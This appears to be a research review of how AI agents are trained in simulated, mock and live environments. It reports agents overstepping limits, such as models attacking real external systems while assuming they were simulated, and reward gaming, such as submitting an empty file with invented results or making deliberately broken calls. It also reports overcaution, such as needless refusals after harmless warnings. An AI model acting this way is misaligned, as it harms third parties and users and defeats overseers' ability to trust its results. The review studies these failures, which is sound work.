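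A good experiment would train two copies of an agent from the same starting point, with side effects lowering the reward for only one of them. Both would then do the same tasks in safely isolated settings, some that look simulated and some that look real. If training creates a habit of carelessness, the copy that was not penalized should be more careless in both kinds of setting. If the carelessness depends on believing that the setting is simulated, the copies should differ only in settings that look simulated.

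The realistic setting would have to be convincing. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) suggests this is feasible, since its simulated deployments produced signs of test awareness at no more than 2.6 times the rate in production. The task itself can also reveal that the agent is being tested, even in a realistic setting. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates the clues in the task from those in the setting by running ordinary tasks from real use in a test environment.

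### Models that reached real systems by accident

Several accidents in 2026 roughly reproduced the second half of this experiment. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September, describes four security exercises in which Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. The models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and some carried on for hours.

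Anthropic said in July that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It now considers that claim too strong, since it rested on what the models had written about their own beliefs. In the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, separate copies of the model each saw one piece of evidence by itself, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated evidence as real at only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model read the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It calls a second problem recklessness, meaning a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

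Replays of the incident partly support both explanations. At one decision point, adding signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went outside the exercise stayed at about 45%, which is consistent with habit. But when told plainly that the system was real, it never continued by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It seems to have assumed the system was simulated until it was certain otherwise, when it should have assumed the system was real until it was certain otherwise.

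Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, so a belief in simulation cannot explain what it did. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate at which the model acted against it, from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and a direct note from the operator lowered it to zero.

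The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident with Mythos 5, which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the person it was targeting was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. When asked, the model then usually said that continuing would harm a real person, but it continued in every replay. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

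These replays are stronger evidence for habit than Anthropic's. The difference may be due to where the information appeared. In Anthropic's tests, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Newer Claude models did better in both investigations, but this may not mean that they are more careful with real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 rarely suspected that its alignment was being tested, whereas the newer models often did. In Anthropic's simulated security exercises, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of attempts, always after correctly saying that the environment was simulated.

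### How much of this is causal evidence?

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so many training environments are simulations, but it did not test this.

The records contain little evidence that training directly rewarded Mythos 5 for excusing reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that the setting was simulated. The model did this in about 0.025% of training episodes, and the excuse became rarer as training went on. Many of these episodes came from faulty computer tasks in which the intended solution was unavailable. But the count includes only excuses that the model wrote down, so it would not include an agent that simply stopped asking before deleting a folder.

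In a case that resembles the worked example, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where only stopping earned a reward. The second was trained without these tasks and was penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now says removing the tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour. Because the two versions differed in more than one way, comparing them can't isolate the effect of the penalty on questions.

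Two comparisons come closer to establishing a cause. Anthropic trained another copy of Mythos 5 from a checkpoint midway through training, using more tasks that teach limits. Its biased reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic also trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged cheating. The variant carried out a simulated attack on an outside company in 38% of attempts, while none of eight ordinary models did so.

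So there is causal evidence that the behaviour rewarded in training can make an agent more or less reckless elsewhere, but no direct evidence that resetting the environment has this effect. None of these studies trained copies of an agent that differed only in whether side effects counted, then compared how the copies behaved on real systems.

### Remedies and their cost in caution

Researchers have long penalised agents for side effects. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces the idea to 2019 work on agents that lose reward for making states unreachable, for example by deleting the only copy of something. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) tested a version of this for language-model agents. Code checks each action, subtracts reward for specific bad actions, such as running a destructive command, and adds reward when the agent meets a requirement, such as checking before making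 a change.

On a set of command-line tasks, a small agent committed 3.71 violations per attempt when trained only on outcomes and 0.66 when trained with the penalties and credits. It also took about three times as many productive actions with them, so it had not become passive. But it completed only about one task in ten under either method, so the result may not hold for a capable agent. When Li and Shi used the penalty without a reward for the outcome, the agent's success fell to zero in every run, because doing nothing was the surest way to avoid the penalty.

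A penalty that is too large can make an agent too cautious. In the shared-drive example, let *L* be the penalty for a harmful deletion and *p* the chance that a deletion is harmful. Asking the user is the better choice when *pL* is above 0.02. If nobody is there to answer, giving up is the better choice when *pL* is above 1. With *L* = 10, the agent asks when the risk exceeds 0.2%, or gives up above 10% if nobody can answer. With *L* = 100, those thresholds fall to 0.02% and 1%, so the agent would interrupt the user over almost every folder and abandon many tasks that a sensible person would finish.

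A developer can also make consequences occur before the reset. Later in the same task, the user might ask for a file from the deleted folder, and the agent would fail. If this happened in only 2% of tasks, deleting at once would still average 0.98, no worse than asking, but at 20% the average would fall to 0.80, as in reality. The developer can therefore make dangerous cases more common instead of increasing the penalty, though the agent may then become too cautious about deleting folders that nobody would miss. The studies above did not test this remedy.

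Penalties alone may not teach an agent to ask. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, which compares ways of learning from negative examples, no trained version learned to ask which contact the user meant when this was unclear. Li and Shi got unreliable results without the credits and a few demonstrations of correct behaviour. Training can reinforce asking only if the agent sometimes asks. Li and Shi give the credit only for a check that the task still requires, because a credit for every question would encourage needless ones.

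Some agents are already too cautious. On ClawsBench, GPT-5.4 refused to proceed in 39 attempts after seeing a harmless warning that authentication was off, which partly explains its low rate of unsafe actions. But asking for approval need not reduce success. In Qu and colleagues' tests, OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks, slightly more than the three less restrictive products, although this excludes attempts that ran out of time. A developer can therefore have the software request approval for irreversible actions, even if the agent has learned not to ask. This protects users only if they read each request before approving it.

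## Does what agents learn in simulation carry over to real users and services?

The most direct way to judge a simulator is to train an agent in it and then test the agent with real people or on live services, but few studies do this. So far, training on copies of websites has helped agents perform better on live websites, while training with simulated users has had mixed results when the agents were tested with real people.

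### One assistant, several simulated users

Suh and colleagues trained copies of a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. After each conversation of up to five exchanges, two language models scored the assistant from 0 to 10, and GRPO used the average as the reward.

All four simulated users were versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model. In the simplest version, a prompt told the model to role-play a user with a given goal. The second started from a real person's opening message and role-played the rest. The third role-played a user with a random persona, such as an impatient user. The fourth was trained on real users' messages from WildChat.

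The team then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. For at least five turns, each participant saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose the better reply and continued from it.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the simplest role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
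| Trained with the learned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the learned simulator, against trained with the role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-player therefore made no detectable difference to people, although the interval is consistent with a small gain. Participants often found the assistant trained this way thorough but stiff and heavy on bullet points. They described the assistant trained with the learned simulator as more personal and more aware of the conversation, though they sometimes found its replies too long.

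The learned simulator had a second advantage because its conversations began with real opening messages, unlike the simplest role-player's. WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real chatbot conversations, helps separate the effects of the two advantages. Language models other than the training judges checked each reply against a list of requirements, and the assistant that met more of them won the task.

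| User in training | Requirements met | Win rate against untrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Simplest role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Role-player with personas, newer 32-billion-weight model | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Learned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Learned simulator, 32 billion weights | 64.8% | 75.0% |

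Real opening messages account for about 3 points of the 8-point gap between the simplest role-player and the learned simulator of the same size. Personas also helped, but no participant in the human study tried the assistant trained with them. WildBench may favour the learned simulator, since both are based on WildChat.

The learned simulator was better for training assistants when it used a larger model, with most of the improvement between 14 and 32 billion weights. Role-players also benefited from size, but clearly less. The assistant trained with a 32-billion-weight role-player beat the one trained with the 14-billion-weight version 53.3% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Suh and colleagues' conclusion that role-players don't benefit from size is therefore slightly too strong.

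Naous and colleagues found a much narrower gap between the two kinds of simulator. Their 1.5-billion-parameter assistant met 39.8% of WildBench's requirements after training with a role-player and 40.6% after training with an ordinary learned simulator. Starting both simulators from real opening messages may have helped the role-player, as may having the judge score each reply instead of the whole conversation.

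These results are a weak guide to agents that use tools. The assistants were small, the conversations were in English, and the people in Suh and colleagues' study only wrote documents. On WildBench, the learned simulator's advantage over the simplest role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and not statistically significant in maths or coding, so the human study covered the kind of task where the choice of simulator seems to matter most. Booking a flight has a correct answer, as coding does, but the agent also has to get the details from the customer, so the effect could fall anywhere between those for coding and creative writing.

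The learned simulator could not simply play the customer in τ-bench either, because it struggles with long instructions, as other specially trained simulators do.

### Why did CollabLLM find a gain with role-played users?

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reported that people preferred a Llama-3.1-8B assistant after it was trained with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. In the trial, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants: the original model, the original model prompted to ask more questions, or the trained model.

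The paper reports a 17.6% increase in satisfaction, which matches the percentage-point difference between the shares of participants who rated their document "very good", 56.9% with the trained assistant and 39.3% with the original. These percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people, which would give the difference a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 35 points. The true gain could therefore be small, but other measures also favored the trained assistant. Participants using it finished 10.4% faster, and 63.8% found it highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the original.

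Suh and colleagues modelled their human study on this one and used the same three kinds of document, so the writing tasks can't explain the different results. Several other things differed:

| | CollabLLM | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 8 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
| Role-player | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
| Reward | Task result, length and interactivity | Two models' ratings of the conversation |
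| Human test | One assistant per person, with ratings during and after the work | Two assistants side by side, with a choice at every turn |

The reward seems the most likely explanation. To score a reply, Wu and colleagues simulated the next few turns and calculated

*R* = task score − min(*λ* × tokens, 1) + interactivity

where *λ* sets the penalty for length and a language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The interactivity rating can teach an assistant to ask questions even if the simulated user's answers are unrealistic. The role-player then matters less, because the reward already describes part of what people want.

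The choice of human test may also affect the results. When people compare two replies side by side, a complete draft can look better than a question, even if the question would have led to a better document. Rating the final document and timing the work capture that later benefit.

Training on coding help also led a version of CollabLLM to ask more questions in a reading test, including in cases that were already clear. It asked a question in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training, and in 28% of clear cases, up from 10%.

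CollabLLM did not compare its simulator with a learned one, so its results are compatible with Suh and colleagues' finding that learned simulators work better. Researchers could train models with CollabLLM's reward and each kind of simulator, then repeat the same human trial to measure how much each kind contributes.

### From copied websites to live ones

Websites allow a cleaner test, because an agent trained on copies can attempt tasks on the live web. *WebHarbor* (2026) introduces 153 copies of real websites, which coding agents built and people checked. The paper compares a 4-billion-parameter agent trained on 123 of these copies with OpenWebRL-4B, which was trained on 704 live sites. Both agents started from the same weights and were trained with the same learning algorithm.

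| Test | Judge | Before training | Trained on live sites | Trained on copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (live sites) | Language model | 60.2% | 74.1% | 81.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | Language model | 47.0% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| WebArena (self-hosted sites) | Code | 26.1% | 20.4% | 28.8% |
| New tasks in WebHarbor | Code | 29.1% | 19.7% | 30.0% |

Training on copied sites evidently did not hurt the agent's performance on live ones. The agent had never trained on a copy of any WebVoyager site, so it can't have memorised those pages. But the live figures for OpenWebRL-4B come from an earlier paper, and live sites change. *WebHarbor* found 22% of WebVoyager tasks outdated, and bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. Of the 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks that all three agents could attempt, 128 only required finding information, so the results give little evidence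 about bookings or purchases on live sites.

Training on copies added 21 and 23 points on tests where a language model judged success, but only 1 to 3 points where code did. On the new WebHarbor tasks, the success rate rose from 35.5% to 41.5% under a model-based judge but barely rose when checked by code. The training reward came from GPT-4.1 reading the agent's final answer, so the agent may partly have learned to write answers that satisfy such judges. The tests also differ in other ways, and having people check a sample of the live attempts would help separate the explanations.

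Scores on copies of websites also overstate success on the live sites. Four agents scored 4.4 to 18.8 points higher on copies of the WebVoyager sites than on the live sites, though their ranking stayed the same. The scores were higher partly because nothing blocked the agents on the copies and no content had changed.

Smaller experiments also found gains on the live web. Chae and colleagues trained two agents on successful attempts in their copied sites, leaving out the sites used for testing. On 220 live tasks, success rose from 13.2% to 20.5% for one agent and from 11.4% to 24.6% for the other. The second agent completed only one more task than the same model trained on an existing collection of agent data. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on synthetic websites. The agent succeeded on 27.4% of live WebVoyager tasks, compared with 5.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general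 model of the same size.

Chae and colleagues argue that the gap between simulation and reality is much smaller for websites than for robots, as long as the copy reproduces how the site works. This is plausible for searching and navigation, which work similarly on many sites. There is less evidence that it holds for tools that change records. Simia and DreamGym tested their agents in benchmark software, and none of the studies here moved an agent from a mock payment or booking service to a live one.

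### What happens to an exploit after training?

Suppose an agent learned from a model-emulated database to guess customer IDs instead of asking for them. When a real database returns an error, the agent's next step depends on what it has learned:

| What the agent learned | What it does after the error |
|---|---|
| An exploit that it drops when it stops paying | Asks the customer for the ID |
| A habit that continues without paying | Keeps guessing |
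| A wider disposition to game rewards | Looks for another shortcut, such as reporting a success that didn't happen |

An error message gives the agent a reason to change what it does, but many exploits produce no error. Bao and colleagues' agents learned to go ahead without hearing the customer's "yes", and most real services would respond to that with a normal confirmation. Later complaints won't make the behaviour less likely either, unless the developer keeps training the agent on real outcomes.

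Most research on how learned exploits spread studies the general tendency to use exploits. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks with files and code that could be solved honestly or through shortcuts. In one task, which required training and evaluating a small prediction model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, saw that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results.

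DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited shortcuts in 13.9% of cases (95% interval 10.0–18.5%), compared with 0.6% (0.1–2.6%) for DeepSeek-V3. The two models share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero then learned mainly by reinforcement and V3 mainly by imitation. The comparison shows that a model's tendency to exploit shortcuts can carry over to an environment it has not trained in. It doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because other parts of the models' later training also differed.

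A low exploit rate on easy tasks may not hold on harder ones. When Thaman made tasks harder to complete honestly but left the shortcuts unchanged, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8% and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. No model's rate fell. Restricting access to files and tightening the checks reduced the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no loss of task success. These changes removed opportunities to cheat, but the models might still take others elsewhere.

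Other studies trained models to exploit rewards and then tested them in new settings. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that reward hacking learned in a toy environment carried over to standard programming problems, though less often to harder ones. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised the rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. If that result holds more widely, an agent that learns to flatter a lenient simulated customer could also become more likely to cheat on a database check.

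Learning to hack rewards in training can also affect an agent's other behavior. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which a model learned to hack rewards in coding environments. The model later cooperated with malicious goals and took actions resembling sabotage.

Thaman's tasks, Countdown-Code and the Anthropic study involve code and no simulated customers. Williams and colleagues' manipulative chatbots learned from simulated users, but their tests also used simulated users. None of these studies followed an exploit from a simulated customer or a mock service to a real one. The evidence makes a lasting disposition plausible but doesn't show how often ordinary simulator errors produce one.

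### Can a second simulator stand in for people?

A cheaper test is to pair the agent with a simulator that wasn't used in training, as the MIMESIS experiments did with nine simulators. Suh and colleagues' study is especially useful because it has both simulated and human results for the same assistants. The table shows average scores out of 100 with different users in training and testing.

| User in the test | Untrained | Trained with simplest role-player | Trained with persona role-player | Trained with learned simulator |
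|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second learned simulator, from other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the simplest role-player scored 88.5 with that role-player and 72.9 with the learned simulator. Some of this drop is because the learned simulator is a harder user for every assistant. The trained assistant's lead over the untrained one is a fairer measure, and it shrank from 20 points to 12.

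The held-out test correctly favoured the assistant trained with the learned simulator, but it also showed a 12-point gain for the role-play-trained assistant that people didn't notice. This is probably because the test scores came from the same kind of judging as the training reward, so any advantage the assistant had gained by adapting to those judges could carry over to the test. A held-out test should therefore change the judge as well as the simulator.

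Whether a second simulator reveals a difference between assistants also depends on how it differs from the first. When the simplest role-player acted as the test user, assistants trained with that role-player performed about as well as those trained with the learned simulator. Short tests can also miss a difference. When the learned simulator acted as the test user, assistants trained with it had an advantage over those trained with a role-player that used real opening messages, and this advantage grew as conversations got longer.

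Two other studies suggest that simulators can rank systems well despite behaving unrealistically. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model played a search user and judged the results. Its rankings of search systems agreed closely with those of the US standards institute NIST (Kendall's τ of up to 0.91), but its messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), scores from simulated users agreed with 78.5% of the preferences that 45 people expressed between cooking assistants, although the simulated users spoke far more often than people did. The study compared only three assistants, so it tests a single ranking.

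It is easier to use a simulator to rank systems that never trained with it than to judge an agent that did, because training reinforces whatever behavior the simulator overrates. A simulator held out from training also stops being an independent test if the developer keeps using it to choose between versions of the agent, because those choices favor versions that benefit from its errors.

Held-out simulators are therefore best used to reject weak agents during development, with people testing the few that remain. Testing with people need not be expensive. Suh and colleagues paid 283 participants $10 each, or $2,830 in total.

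## Which kind of environment should be used for which training?

Most developers combine several kinds of environment. They run real software where they can get a copy of it, and generate mock services or emulate tools where they can't. Users are harder to simulate, and the coding company Cursor now does some of its training on real users.

### What developers combine

*Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes an early mixture of simulated and real environments. Moonshot collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real tools and invented over 20,000 others. A simulator answered calls to these tools, tracked changes and sometimes produced partial failures, while language models played the users. A judge kept the successful conversations for the agent to imitate. For coding, where Moonshot considered authenticity crucial, the agent's code ran in real sandboxes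 and tests scored it.

Simulated tools are less risky for imitation than for reinforcement learning, because imitation doesn't reward the agent for finding the simulator's errors. The judge can still keep a conversation that succeeded only because of one of those errors.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, used generated services for reinforcement learning too. According to *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), its agent practised coding in real sandboxes and other tool use in mock services built from generated code and databases. The mock services covered more than 20 domains, each with over 60 tools. Adding tools at random could make the databases inconsistent, so that a correct solution failed and was penalised in training. Meituan's program therefore adds a tool only when the data it depends on already exist. Training also introduces noise gradually to prepare the agent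 for imperfect real services.

Cursor's training environment is even closer to its product. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the company's coding model in separate virtual machines connected to a copy of the production backend. Cursor deliberately makes some tools check their inputs more strictly than in production, which makes the task harder and encourages precise calls.

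Developers now commonly use real sandboxes at very large scale. Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, trained in 51 million of them, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* (codepointer). *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 coding runs in two weeks. It estimates that the sandboxes cost only 1.7–4.0% as much as the graphics processors in three of the four groups of runs. At that price, developers have little reason to emulate software that can run in a sandbox. The case for simulation is stronger for services they can't copy, such as Gmail or a bank's payment system.

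But real software doesn't guarantee correct rewards. When Yan and colleagues ran 500 reference solutions under different conditions, the verdict changed for 15, 11 of them when the sandbox had no internet access. An earlier agent had used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests. The team now checks before training that each reference solution passes and an empty one fails. In two tasks, the empty one passed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which reports running millions of sandboxes at once, notes that agents frequently try to hack rewards or accidentally crash the environment.

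### Training on live users

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains why Cursor trains on real use as well as in simulated coding environments. Simulation works well and remains Cursor's main method, but a person is much harder to simulate than a computer. Training on live users avoids the errors a user simulator would introduce.

Each cycle takes about five hours:

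1. Users work with the current version of the model, producing billions of tokens (pieces of text).
2. Cursor converts their reactions into rewards and updates the model's weights.
3. The new version takes a set of tests, to catch any serious loss of ability.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data come from the version in training. But a live user normally makes each request once, so there are none of the repeated attempts that GRPO needs to compare. The rewards are also noisy, and Jackson and colleagues need large batches to make progress.

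In a randomised comparison, users kept the new model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The delay before responses also fell by 10.3%, so speed may explain some of the improvement. The team gives no margins of error.

The model also learned to game the real feedback. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make broken calls on purpose on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The model also put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward. The faulty reward from real users had taught the model to ask too many questions, the opposite of what an agent can learn from simulated customers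 who volunteer everything.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users notice when a model doesn't help them. That is true of failures users can see. But users may keep code with a security flaw they haven't noticed, and the model is then rewarded for writing it.

Live training also makes users part of an experiment. The team does not discuss consent. At a minimum, users should know that their reactions train the model and be able to refuse without losing the service. Even that leaves out other people the agent affects, such as the recipient of an email it sends.

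Testing before release can't rule out rare harm. If an update does serious damage in one of every 10,000 sessions, a set of 1,000 test tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. If users then run 200,000 sessions before the next update, about 20 of those sessions will cause serious damage. Coding is one of the safer areas for live training because programmers can often review and undo an edit. Live training is harder to justify for an agent that sends money or advises people in distress, especially since chatbots trained on simulated ratings learned to single out the few users they could manipulate.

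### The options compared

Li and colleagues' survey recommends code when a developer can write down the rules of an environment, and a language model when the environment is open-ended or depends on broad knowledge. *ToolVerse* (2026) and *EnvFactory* (2026) both promote coded environments over emulated ones. *EnvFactory* warns that training on invented responses may not carry over to real applications, though Simia's results suggest that this problem is not inevitable.

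The table compares tools and services with live use. Entries marked † are judgements.

| | Sandboxed real service | Mock service | Model-emulated tool | Live use by real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Real code, but results can depend on settings, as Yan and colleagues found | Depends on checks against the real service; ClawsBench's team found 11 recurring kinds of bug | Weak at tracking changes, according to *ToolVerse* | Real users and systems, as Jackson and colleagues point out |
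| Cost per rollout | 1.7–4.0% on top of processor costs for Yan and colleagues | Very low† | One model call for most responses† | Little extra computing, but users bear the cost of mistakes† |
| Setup effort | A working copy, plus tests for each task† | $3.60 and 84 minutes per copied website for Chae and colleagues | Low; *EnvFactory* describes rapid prototyping | Many users, and the data systems that Jackson and colleagues describe |
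| Repeatability | High if conditions stay fixed, as Yan and colleagues' checks require | Exact, according to Li and colleagues' survey | Low unless the developer stores earlier responses† | Very low, because people remember and circumstances change† |
| Breadth | Software the developer can obtain† | More than 20 domains in *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* | More than 20,000 tools in GTM | Whatever current users ask for† |
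| Ease of exploitation | Moderate; *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports frequent attempts | Moderate, but the developer can repair the code† | High, because the agent's words can influence the responses† | Moderate; Jackson and colleagues describe two exploits |
| Possible harm | Low unless isolation fails, as it did in a check by Yan and colleagues | Almost none during training† | Almost none during training† | Real losses for users and others† |

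In that isolation check, six sandboxes labelled as having no internet access could all reach the internet. The label had no effect unless a separate component installed the network block. The system now rejects the label if it can't install the block.

### Choosing an environment

A developer can choose an environment for each part of a task by answering four questions:

1. **What must the agent learn?** If it has to learn a service's exact rules, it needs the real software or a mock that the developer has checked against it. If it only has to choose a tool and read the answer, an emulated tool may be enough.
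2. **Which errors would flatter the agent?** The developer should look for unearned rewards, such as a refund that goes through twice, and fix those parts of the simulation first.
3. **Can code check success?** If not, the reward needs a judge other than the simulated user, and the developer needs real people's ratings to test that judge.
4. **What would a mistake cost?** Live practice is reasonable only if people have agreed to it and will notice mistakes soon enough to undo them.

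A refund agent has to learn the shop's rules, get the right details from the customer and wait for a clear "yes". The simulation errors that would most make the agent look better than it is are a payment tool that accepts forbidden refunds and a customer who agrees to everything. A mock service with strict permissions and occasional lost responses, paired with a simulated customer who withholds details until asked, would address both. Code can check most of the result, but not whether the customer agreed. Since a mistake costs someone money, the agent should at first only propose live refunds for an employee to approve.

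A web research agent has to find and compare sources, so it needs real pages. An emulated search engine could invent a page that supports the agent's guess. Saved pages give repeatable results but don't cover every search, so some training should use the live web, with read-only access through a proxy, a program that filters the agent's requests. Cursor's training environments also use a proxy to control internet access.

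Code or a simple judge can check short factual answers, but long research reports also need human judgement. To create questions with short answers, Meituan links facts from Wikipedia pages, then obscures names, dates and places. Another agent looks for other answers, and Meituan keeps the question only if the original answer is the only correct one. An agent can still guess correctly from partial evidence, so Meituan trains it to imitate examples in which the agent verifies every condition in the question.

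A tutoring assistant has to teach students to solve problems on their own. Code can check its arithmetic, and simulated students can give it practice at asking questions before explaining. But simulated students provide little evidence of whether it teaches well, because they could claim to understand any explanation, and the model playing them may have known the subject before the lesson. To measure how well it teaches, the developer needs a trial in which real students, with their own or their parents' consent, take a test some weeks after the lesson. Rewarding immediate satisfaction would be risky, since students may prefer a tutor who gives them the answers.

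### A budget example

Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of real tasks, and the developer has $10,000 to improve it. An emulated rollout costs $0.05, while a rollout on the real service costs $1 because the service charges for each test request. The developer can buy 200,000 emulated rollouts or 10,000 real ones.

Assume that *n* rollouts raise real success by

*c* × (1 − 2^(−*n*/20,000))

percentage points, where *c* is the most that practice of that kind can add. Let *c* be 15 for emulated practice, because some of what the agent learns works only in the emulator, and 25 for real practice. If real practice follows emulated practice, it closes the remaining gap to 25 at the same rate. The table shows the gain in percentage points for this budget and a larger one.

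| How the developer spends the money | $10,000 | $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All on emulated practice | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| All on real practice | 7.3 | 20.6 |
| $5,000 on emulated practice, then the rest on real practice | 16.2 | 22.8 |

Emulation alone beats real practice alone only on the small budget, while emulated practice followed by real practice is best on both budgets. The numbers are invented, but DreamGym found a similar advantage for combining the two in its experiments. If a real rollout cost little more than an emulated one, as with Amazon's coding sandboxes, real practice alone would be best.

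These gains hold only if the agent finds no serious exploit. Suppose there is a 20% chance that emulated training teaches the agent such an exploit, and that its real success rate then falls from 40% to 20% instead of rising to 55%. A developer who spends the whole $10,000 on emulated training and releases the agent unchecked can expect a success rate of 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 20% = 48%.

Now suppose the developer spends $100 of that money on 100 real test rollouts, and keeps the old agent if the new one succeeds fewer than 38 times. The chance of a wrong decision is below 1 in 1,000 in either case, so the expected success rate rises by 4 points, to 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 40% = 52%. The same $100 would have bought 2,000 emulated rollouts, which at the end of training would have added about 0.001 points. Even if the chance of an exploit were only 1 in 1,000, the check would add more than that, at 0.02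 points. If the test needed people at $10 per conversation, 100 conversations would cost $1,000, but taking that money from emulated training would lose only about 0.015 points.

At the start of training, the first $100 of emulated practice adds about one point, and there is little to check yet. Checks become more valuable as the gains from practice shrink and the agent has more time to find exploits.

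A sample of 100 catches only large failures and can easily miss rare mistakes, such as a duplicate refund. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two agents takes about 1,500 rollouts of each.
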